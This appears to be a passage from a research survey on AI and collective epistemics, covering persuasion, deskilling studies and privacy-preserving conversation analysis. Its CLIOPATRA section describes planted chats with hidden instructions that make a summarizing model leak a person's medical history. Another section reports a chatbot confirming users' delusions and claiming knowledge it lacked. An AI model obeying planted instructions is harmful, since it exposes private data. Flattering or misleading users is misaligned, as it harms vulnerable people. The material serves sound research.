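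Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about AI and misinformation were exaggerated. AI makes false content easier to produce, but the internet already contained far more of it than anyone could read, and a small minority of people consume most of it because they go looking for it. AI can make fakes more realistic, but crude ones already convinced people who wanted to believe them. Simon and colleagues also doubted that personalized messages would be much more persuasive, and the later finding of a 0.4-point gain supports that doubt.

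Simon and Altay concluded in 2025 that AI had had little visible effect on the results of the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in those elections and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. Many of the deceptive ones would also have been cheap to make without AI.

But most of this evidence is about images, audio and posts, and conversation is more persuasive than a fixed message. The argument about demand also applies less well to chatbots. People who share a fake video may have been looking for something like it, but someone who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates wants accurate information and may not notice that one side's claims are less reliable. Private conversations also leave no public trace for researchers to count after an election.

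These replies show that AI could influence elections in ways the 2024 studies would have missed, but not that it has. A shift of 0.12 points would not be noticeable in an election result, so the lack of an obvious swing is evidence against large effects but doesn't rule out small ones. The skeptics seem to be right about a flood of fake content. Their case is weaker for chatbots that voters choose to consult, which were a smaller part of political life when the skeptics first made it.

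### What companies and regulators count as severe

AI companies once seemed likely to treat persuasion as a standard safety problem. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023), its policy on severe risks from its models, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. At the framework's highest level of persuasion risk, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The strongest recent results are far from that level. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI.

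In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. The new version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

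Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework lists the abilities that would require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behavior "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to fine developers of such models from August 2026.

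| Policy | What it counts as severe | Could slow, diffuse influence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mass casualties or enormous economic damage, either sudden or irreversible | Only if someone could measure the damage and show that it was irreversible |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm from large, systematic changes in belief and behavior | Perhaps, if many conversations added up to a large change |
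| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior in large populations or among important decision-makers | Yes, if it was strategic |

OpenAI's criteria almost rule out slow influence. If a society gradually became worse at judging evidence, the damage might be hard to undo, but nobody could show this in advance or put a dollar figure on it. A company has some reason for such strict criteria, because its staff would have no clear point at which to stop a release if nobody could measure the threshold. But Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that policies based on dangerous abilities leave out long-term effects, such as the decline of democratic norms, and let the industry avoid responsibility for them.

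The EU's definition fits diffuse influence best because it covers whole populations and sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage. Its weak point is the word "strategic". The definition would cover a government that used coordinated personas to turn a country against a treaty, but probably not a dozen popular chatbots that all happened to leave out the same argument against the treaty. The code also asks developers to look for other risks to society as a whole, so a company could choose to assess the chatbot case, but the definition of manipulation wouldn't require it to.

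A threshold for diffuse influence would have to account for how far one conversation moves one person, how long the effect lasts, and how many people the system reaches. Experiments like Hackenburg and colleagues' can measure the first two. For the most part, only the companies that run chatbots know how many people the chatbots reach and what they tell those people about politics.

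## Dependence on AI for knowledge and reasoning

Epistemic dependence is reliance on a source for beliefs that one cannot or does not check. It differs from emotional reliance on a chatbot, although some people have both. Everyone has to believe many things they can't check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, says he has no evidence for an almost endless list of his beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. A misleading chatbot does more damage when people can't check what it tells them.

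Hardwig argues that such dependence is often rational. A patient who trusts a diagnosis has good reasons to think that the doctor has good reasons for it. The patient's reasons, such as the doctor's training, concern the doctor and add nothing to the medical evidence. But the patient would probably do worse by reading a little and diagnosing themselves. They can ask other doctors whether this one is competent, but then they depend on those doctors. However long this chain gets, it must end with someone who has examined the evidence.

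Hardwig accepts that people can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Patients often can't tell when a doctor is doing this, but other doctors have a better chance because they can test the doctor's argument. A layperson's trust in experts is therefore reasonable partly because experts check one another.

### When depending on AI is worse

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner wants to know whether she can also take an antibiotic. Asking a chatbot could be worse than asking her doctor or checking a medical encyclopedia for several reasons. The most obvious is that the chatbot might be less reliable, though it might also be more reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial with written medical cases in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored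 74%. Trusting the chatbot may be quite reasonable if it has done well in tests on questions like hers. But a company can change its chatbot overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so a good record is less of a guarantee for a chatbot than for a doctor.

People might also lose the ability to notice errors. The woman could never spot errors about drug interactions, but her pharmacist can, so the pharmacist's skill matters here. Professional knowledge doesn't always protect people from bad AI advice. Sánchez reports that doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that wrong advice misled even doctors trained in using AI.

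The pharmacist can catch a mistake only by using an independent source. If the pharmacist asks the same chatbot, nobody has looked at any more evidence. Asking another company's chatbot helps only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) adds that search engines gave people several documents to compare, whereas a chatbot merges its sources into one fluent answer and makes evaluating them optional.

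Finally, only a few companies provide the most popular chatbots. A doctor who is wrong about the antibiotic endangers their own patients, but a popular chatbot could give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. A widely used encyclopedia can also mislead many people, but a chatbot's mistake is harder to catch because it appears in private conversations rather than on a page that any pharmacist can read and report.

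Apart from reliability, these conditions depend largely on what other people do. The woman may be right to trust the chatbot even if her society as a whole relies on it too much. Trusting it may even make her safer, since Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI could check a professional's advice for conflicts of interest and help people ask better questions. The chatbot would then be her second source, unless her doctor had already asked it.

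### Learning less and losing skills

Most experiments on AI and skill measure how well people learn something new, not whether they lose a skill they already have. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied math students at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment in fall 2023 involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms. They practiced in four 90-minute sessions, using their textbooks and notes, a standard GPT-4 chatbot, or a version of the chatbot that gave hints without revealing answers.

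KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with only books, but scored 17% worse on a later test without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students used the chatbot as a "crutch". Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as those with only books. The experiment covered about 15% of one semester's material at one school, so the students might have caught up later.

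Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average scores of 50% for those who had used AI and 67% for the others. The paper also reports the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. Those with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

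The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. How people used AI also seemed to matter. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who chose to ask about concepts. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much people remembered later. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with tools that write code more independently, because users no longer have to think about what to ask.

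In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. The paper reports that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, though people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. People also asked more often when help cost less.

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centers. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison,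 changes in the patients or working conditions could also explain the drop.

A separate randomized trial, which Sánchez also describes, found that AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while doctors were using it. A hospital that always uses the software might find more adenomas even if its doctors' own skill declined. The hospital would notice the decline only when the software failed or missed something.

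A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
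| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after AI than before it. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a range of 11% to 47%. The ranges overlap, so a modest loss of skill among experienced doctors would fit both studies.

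The evidence from brain recordings is weaker. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people writing essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), people who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it, and some effects lingered when they later wrote alone. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticize the small sample, the analysis of the recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency. Even if the results hold, reduced brain activity during a task isn't necessarily harmful, since someone using a calculator presumably also does less mental work.

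*PAUSE* also describes a much larger analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing a lasting effect outside the laboratory, though other things in students' lives also changed over those years.

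### When AI tutors help

AI help can improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people working on algebra or statistics problems to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with no help.

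The title's claim that the two kinds of hints were equivalent is slightly too strong. The difference between them wasn't statistically significant, but with 274 people split among three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Hints did no harm in the Turkish experiment either, whereas a chatbot that gave away answers did. One explanation is that AI helps students learn only if they still have to do the thinking themselves. But the Turkish students with hints did no better on the test than those without AI, possibly because those without AI had textbooks and notes, while Pardos and Bhandari's comparison group had no help at all.

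### From individual to collective loss

Individuals can learn less without society knowing less, since most people never catch errors in medicine or physics anyway. Hila distinguishes local threats, in which individuals hand their learning and reasoning to chatbots, from global threats, in which so many do so that society's shared beliefs are less well supported. Once enough people have lower standards, fewer can improve what a field knows ("diffusion of ignorance"), and mistakes spread from one person or organization to the next ("transmission of error"). Global threats can also worsen local ones, because someone surrounded by people who don't check claims has less reason to check them.

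Errors could survive longer if readers lose both interest in checking claims and skill at spotting mistakes, because the two losses multiply. Suppose 1% of readers check an incorrect claim in a popular article, and half of those who check notice the error. On average, it takes 1 / (0.01 × 0.5), or 200, readers before one of them notices. If half as many readers check and they are also half as likely to notice, it takes 800.

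An error could last for years if specialists stop checking for it, but nothing changes if the only people who stop are those who would never have noticed it. Dellsén similarly argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself may be a poor rule for everybody but is still the right ideal for experts. AI could also check every article within minutes and remove many errors that readers would have missed. People would then mainly need to catch the errors that the AI didn't recognize, and they would have had little practice.

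The evidence becomes thinner with each step from individual to collective loss:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People let AI do work from which they would have learned | Experiments and the tutoring records |
| They learn less or lose skills | Several experiments on learning; conflicting studies of experienced doctors |
| They notice fewer errors | The programmers' quiz and studies of doctors who received wrong advice, but little about everyday life |
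| Errors survive longer in shared knowledge | None of these studies measured this |
| Lower standards spread and make individuals check even less | Conjecture |

There is a little evidence that one person's reliance on AI can affect others. The education think tank FutureEd describes a 2026 draft study, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish math experiment, said that teachers seemed to have AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the quality wasn't good enough. Students can be worse off in this way even if they never use AI themselves, though this is a much smaller harm than a society losing its ability to correct its mistakes.

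### Earlier tools and the growth of knowledge

People who worry about these effects have to explain why writing, calculators and computers didn't cause the same problem. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) accepts that such tools often led people to reorganize and specialize their mental work rather than weakening their abilities. Few people now calculate square roots by hand, and this hasn't harmed science.

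Growing dependence can even be a sign of growing knowledge. Hardwig describes a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many wouldn't have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig suggests that in such cases the community may know the result even though no single member does.

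Gutoreva and colleagues reply that AI can also explain, weigh evidence and recommend what to do, which are the skills people used to supervise earlier tools. This difference is real but not decisive. In Hardwig's example, somebody understood each part of the experiment. The community could probably depend on AI just as safely if some people still understood each part well enough to notice when the AI was wrong. Hila also allows for a self-correcting future, in which reliable knowledge stops growing, which gives people a reason to reason for themselves again. They would have to notice the problem and still know how to fix it.

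Research can't yet show which future is more likely. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure whether people learn but not at the scale of actual AI use, while records of AI use have that scale but don't show what people can do without it. Comparison groups are also becoming harder to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

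The same AI-assisted work can come from someone who is learning with AI or from someone who is avoiding practice. Supervised competitions and exams offer one way to tell them apart. Song Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming website from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the participants in two international contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting programmers who learn with AI and excluding those who use it to avoid practice. If so, a profession could let people use AI freely and still find out who had acquired the skill.

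Researchers would have to look at what happens when AI is wrong to tell the two futures apart, because when it is right, people who don't understand their work can get results as good as people who do. If AI is like the calculator, people will get worse at the tasks they hand over, but specialists will still catch the AI's mistakes, and errors in textbooks, software and medical guidelines will last no longer than they do now. If Hila's fears are justified, specialists will miss more of the AI's mistakes each year, and published errors will take longer to correct. Researchers could test whether specialists are missing more mistakes by regularly giving them AI answers with known errors. They could also compare how long similar published errors lasted before and after a field adopted AI, though they could count only the errors that someone eventually found.

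## Measuring effects across millions of conversations while protecting privacy

Experiments measure how AI affects people who agreed to take part, usually over hours or weeks. Chatbot companies have records of how people use AI outside experiments, but those records are full of names, illnesses and business secrets. Aggregate usage analysis is a way to look for patterns across many conversations without exposing any individual's text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented system of this kind, which Anthropic built and now calls Anthropic Insights.

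### How Clio works

Suppose Dana asks Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how to get a loan back from her brother, who owns the only bakery in their village. If her conversation is in the sample, Clio handles it in six steps:

1. Anthropic draws a random sample, which has ranged from 25,000 conversations to more than two million.
2. A small, cheap language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. Dana's might become "advice on recovering a loan from a relative".
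3. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
4. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. A larger model reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
6. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that could identify a person, a small business or a small community.

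An analyst might then learn that 0.2% of the sample asked about loans within families, but would learn nothing about a bakery. Analyzing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

Anthropic relaxes these rules when it looks for abuse by skipping steps 4 and 6 and letting a few authorized staff trace the results back to accounts. One such search found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they were a spam operation, which checking conversations one at a time would have missed.

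To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, whereas guessing would get 5% right. On a second set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. People checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate.

To test the privacy protections, the researchers followed 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10% contained private information at the start, and about 1.5% still did after step 2. None of the final summaries did. A language model made these judgments. It had classified about 98% of prepared examples correctly, but both the safeguard and the test would have missed any kind of leak the model couldn't recognize.

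The accuracy figures are also less relevant to epistemic harm than they seem. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they apply to conversation topics, and that the 2024 tests didn't cover judgments about a model's behavior or a user's emotions. Recognizing that a user has stopped thinking critically about vaccines is much harder than recognizing that the conversation is about vaccines.

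### Layered safeguards and formal guarantees

Clio's safeguards work in layers, so that one may catch what another misses, but nobody can prove how much gets through. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee. It requires that adding or removing any one conversation makes almost no difference to what an analyst is likely to see. For any possible result,

probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

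and the same holds with the two swapped. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, including Dana's conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely, ignoring δ. If ε is 1, it can make it 2.7 times as likely.

Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise to counts. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a report on 100 conversations says that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, and hides the third category because it is too small. Anyone can work out from these exact figures that one user was highly frustrated. With noise, the report might give 72% and 27%, and a reader couldn't tell whether the third category contained anybody. Both reports would show that most users were calm, because neither method is meant to hide facts about large groups.

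*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds this guarantee to a system modeled on Clio. It adds noise when it forms the groups and when it counts their members. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords alone. Dana's village could end up in a Clio summary if it got past Clio's instructions, but Urania's summarizing model could receive the village's name only if it was on the keyword list.

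This protection loses detail. Some versions of the list have only about 200 keywords, which might show that people discuss religion with a chatbot but not that the chatbot keeps telling them they are prophets. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time. For someone with 50 conversations in the sample, an ε of 0.1 can grow to 5, which raises e^ε from about 1.1 to about 148. Neither method hides anything from the company, which still has the original chats.

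*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can defeat all of Clio's privacy layers at once. (Kairouz also worked on Urania.) The hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker starts many chats that mention these details, so that Clio groups them with the person's own chat. Instructions hidden in the planted chats tell the summarizing model to name the disease. On a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats, the attack recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

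Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was taking place and most planted chats would never be sampled. For example, if a study samples one conversation in 400 and a group needs 50 members, an attacker would have to plant roughly 20,000 chats, and the target's chat would still have only a one in 400 chance of being sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn of a study in advance, and that malicious users already run very large numbers of automated chats. Their point seems right in principle, because Clio relies mainly on the difficulty of getting enough chats into the sample to stop a determined attacker.

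### Signs of disempowerment

The most relevant study for collective epistemics is *Who's in Charge?*, which used Clio on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways in which a chatbot could leave someone less in charge of their own life. They illustrate these with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

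| What the chatbot could distort | In the forest example | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The person comes to think the forest is only scrubland | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgments | The person is nudged into ranking the economy above the forest | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the chatbot |
| Actions | The chatbot writes a public comment that doesn't reflect the person's view | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

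One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". These ratings describe the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or did next.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software. The chatbot sometimes endorsed what the user already believed, with words like "CONFIRMED", or claimed to know things it could not know, such as what an ex-partner was thinking. It did so more often than it invented facts, which was rare.

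The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's guidance in ways that didn't fit their values. Many of them regretted sending messages it had written, and some wrote "It wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to tell it.

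Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but much less often when they had acted against their values. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings to harm they notice and higher ratings to some of the harm they don't, which fits the experiments on flattery.

Training doesn't necessarily pass this preference on. The researchers had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and picked the answer that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. This barely changed how common disempowering answers were. The reward model was better than raw user ratings in this respect, but it didn't correct the problem.

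The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise was too gradual for the new models to explain all of it. It also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward personal topics can't be the whole explanation. But the people who rate conversations may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

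### What a rare rate means

A rate of one in 1,300 sounds negligible until one multiplies it by the number of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* assumes a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

| Sign in a conversation | Share | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| User in severe distress or otherwise very vulnerable | About 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
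| User seems to have adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |

The second row comes to about 28 million conversations a year. We can't convert this into a number of people because the study didn't track users across conversations. If the risk were the same for everyone, a person who had one conversation a day would have about a 24% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. But a small group of users probably has many of them, while most users have none. That would be a serious problem for those users, but a different one from a slight distortion of everyone's beliefs.

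Estimates of rare events are also very sensitive to mistakes. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. They advise against treating the rates as precise. The same caution applies to OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning.

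### Studies of ordinary use

Other studies describe what people use chatbots for, which is a necessary first step toward measuring effects. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, written with the Harvard economist David Deming, found that about 10% of the world's adults were using it by July 2025. Harvard University (2025) reports that users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the 2.6 billion daily messages. The study left out minors, so it doesn't show how schoolchildren use chatbots, which is one of the most pressing questions about dependence.

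Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives results from 250,000 conversations in a single week. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations, but requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or at most about 25 conversations in the sample. Users more often asked where candidates stood on an issue.

This somewhat eases the fear that people let chatbots choose their candidates. But questions about where candidates stand are much more common, and the answers can also change votes, especially if they leave something out. The week was also well before Election Day, and Anthropic expected political questions to increase.

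### Warnings from public forums

Researchers can also look for early signs of harm without a company's data, for example by tracking how often people on public forums write about feeling attached to a chatbot. Anyone can repeat such a study, because the posts are public. People on forums also describe what happened after they closed the chat, such as a quarrel with a spouse, which a company's records seldom include.

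The main weakness is that people who post about ChatGPT aren't typical users. An early warning is also easier to find after the harm has become news. If 20 topics rise sharply on a forum in one year and only one turns out to be a real problem, a regulator who acted on every rise would be wrong 19 times. To judge how well the method gives early warning, researchers would have to record its warnings in advance and count how many were false.

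### What chat records leave out

Chat records have no comparison group. A man who becomes convinced while talking to Claude that his colleagues are spying on him might have reached the same conclusion alone or on a web forum. In 2025, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT addressed this problem by analyzing emotional conversations with ChatGPT and also running a randomized trial of its effects on well-being. *Who's in Charge?* cites two further trials of sustained AI use, and neither found lasting benefits for well-being. In one, people readily followed the AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. A trial can separate a chatbot's effect from other influences on people's lives, but only for its participants and for the months it lasts.

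The records also cover only one company's product. In the conversations where Claude endorsed users' claims to a cosmic identity, users often cited other chatbots' answers as further proof, but Anthropic cannot see what those chatbots told them. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a second chatbot may confirm a user's false belief, and nobody can measure that harm from one company's data.

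Classifying people's reasoning from text is also difficult. Anthropic's appendix warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. If asked about users' attitudes to running, it might classify someone who wants a book recommendation as disliking exercise. It may also label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". *Who's in Charge?* has an example of this kind of error. Its search for users who treated Claude as an authority also picked up users who made Claude call *them* "Master", and these were the second-largest type it found.

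Even perfect ratings would measure only part of what matters for a society. The study counts losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to live by their values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count. It also rates each conversation separately, so if a million users each got the same sensible but incomplete account of a recession, every conversation would score "none".

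Finally, few of the people in these studies chose to take part. Anthropic relies on its privacy policy, which allows it to analyze combined and anonymized data. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find this invasive, and that results about a group can harm its members even if the results identify nobody. For example, a finding that people who speak a certain language often ask about avoiding taxes could bring suspicion on everyone who speaks it. Asking permission would respect users more, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused, and people with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

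### Access for independent researchers

Companies decide which questions to ask of their data and which answers to publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Companies have a reason to withhold evidence that their products harm people's judgment. Anthropic did publish *Who's in Charge?*, but outsiders can't know what any company has left unpublished.

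In 2024, Gabriel Nicholas argued that researchers should have access to usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial of such access, which the company believes is the first of its kind. Groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the nonprofit evaluator METR, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received only Clio's summaries and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the groups were free to publish findings it disliked.

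Stanford's results are relevant to how much people depend on AI. More than half of the conversations involved consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction, and users usually adapted what Claude wrote rather than copying it. This suggests that most people don't simply hand over their thinking, although someone can rewrite every sentence of a legal letter without checking whether the law in it is right.

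Anthropic still had a good deal of control. It chose three research groups it already knew and trusted, and it paid for the analysis. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mainly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because a badly worded prompt had probably produced misleading results. Anthropic told the researchers about these decisions and released the remaining data publicly. The decisions seem reasonable, but the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check them.

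To protect privacy, the groups could not check Clio's answers against the text of Claude conversations. They had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with older OpenAI models, where they could make that comparison. WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

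Before publishing, Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify users from the results, and they failed. They worked only from the data to be published, so they didn't test the planted chats that Annamalai and colleagues describe. As of August 2026, Anthropic was inviting other researchers to register interest but hadn't decided whether it could expand the program, which had been slow and expensive to run.

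Reuel is helping to lead an alternative, the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyzes real conversations obtained outside the companies. Researchers can read public conversations and correct a model's errors in classifying them, but they can't be sure the conversations are typical. Company data gives them a much more representative sample, but they have to rely on the model's analysis without reading the conversations to check it.

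## Why technical safety research left these harms to other fields

To find out whether AI weakens a society's judgment, researchers need to test models, observe the people who use them and understand how institutions catch mistakes. No single field normally does all three. AI safety researchers mostly study how models behave. Misinformation researchers study false content and how it spreads, AI ethics researchers study power, fairness and accountability, and human-computer interaction researchers study how people use computer systems.

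### One question in four fields

Suppose a newspaper gives its 60 reporters an AI assistant that checks the facts in their drafts. A year later, the editor wants to know whether it has weakened their judgment.

| Field | What its researchers would probably measure | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | How many planted errors the assistant catches, and whether it backs down when a reporter insists | Whether reporters can still catch errors themselves |
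| Misinformation research | False claims in published articles, and how far they spread | Lost skill, as long as the assistant keeps errors out of print |
| AI ethics | Whose sources the assistant trusts, whom its mistakes hurt and who answers for them | Whether the reporters' judgment has changed |
| Human-computer interaction | How often reporters accept wrong suggestions, and whether a different design helps | Effects on readers and on other newspapers with the same assistant |

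Human-computer interaction comes closest to measuring these harms, because its researchers could test reporters with and without an AI assistant. But if 500 newspapers bought the same assistant, and it never checked figures from one government office, reporters at all of them could gradually stop checking those figures too. Safety researchers might record a small gap in what the assistant checks, and misinformation researchers would have nothing to trace until someone discovered that a figure was wrong. None of these fields would routinely measure how much longer the press as a whole takes to discover such errors, although that delay is the harm to collective epistemics.

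These approaches are typical, but many researchers don't follow them. For example, Anthropic supported Shen and Tamkin's experiment on programmers' skills, which could easily have come from a human-computer interaction lab.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers who worried about superintelligence and to a 2016 paper that turned such worries into five engineering problems, including how to stop a system from earning its reward in ways its designers didn't intend. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that its developers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective served. Researchers can work on either question without asking how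 well a population corrects its errors.

### How separate safety and ethics researchers are

Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate safety and ethics research are by looking at who writes papers together. They searched for 216 keywords in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. Only 9.5% of those matched keywords from both fields. They then labeled each author by the keywords in their papers and studied the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

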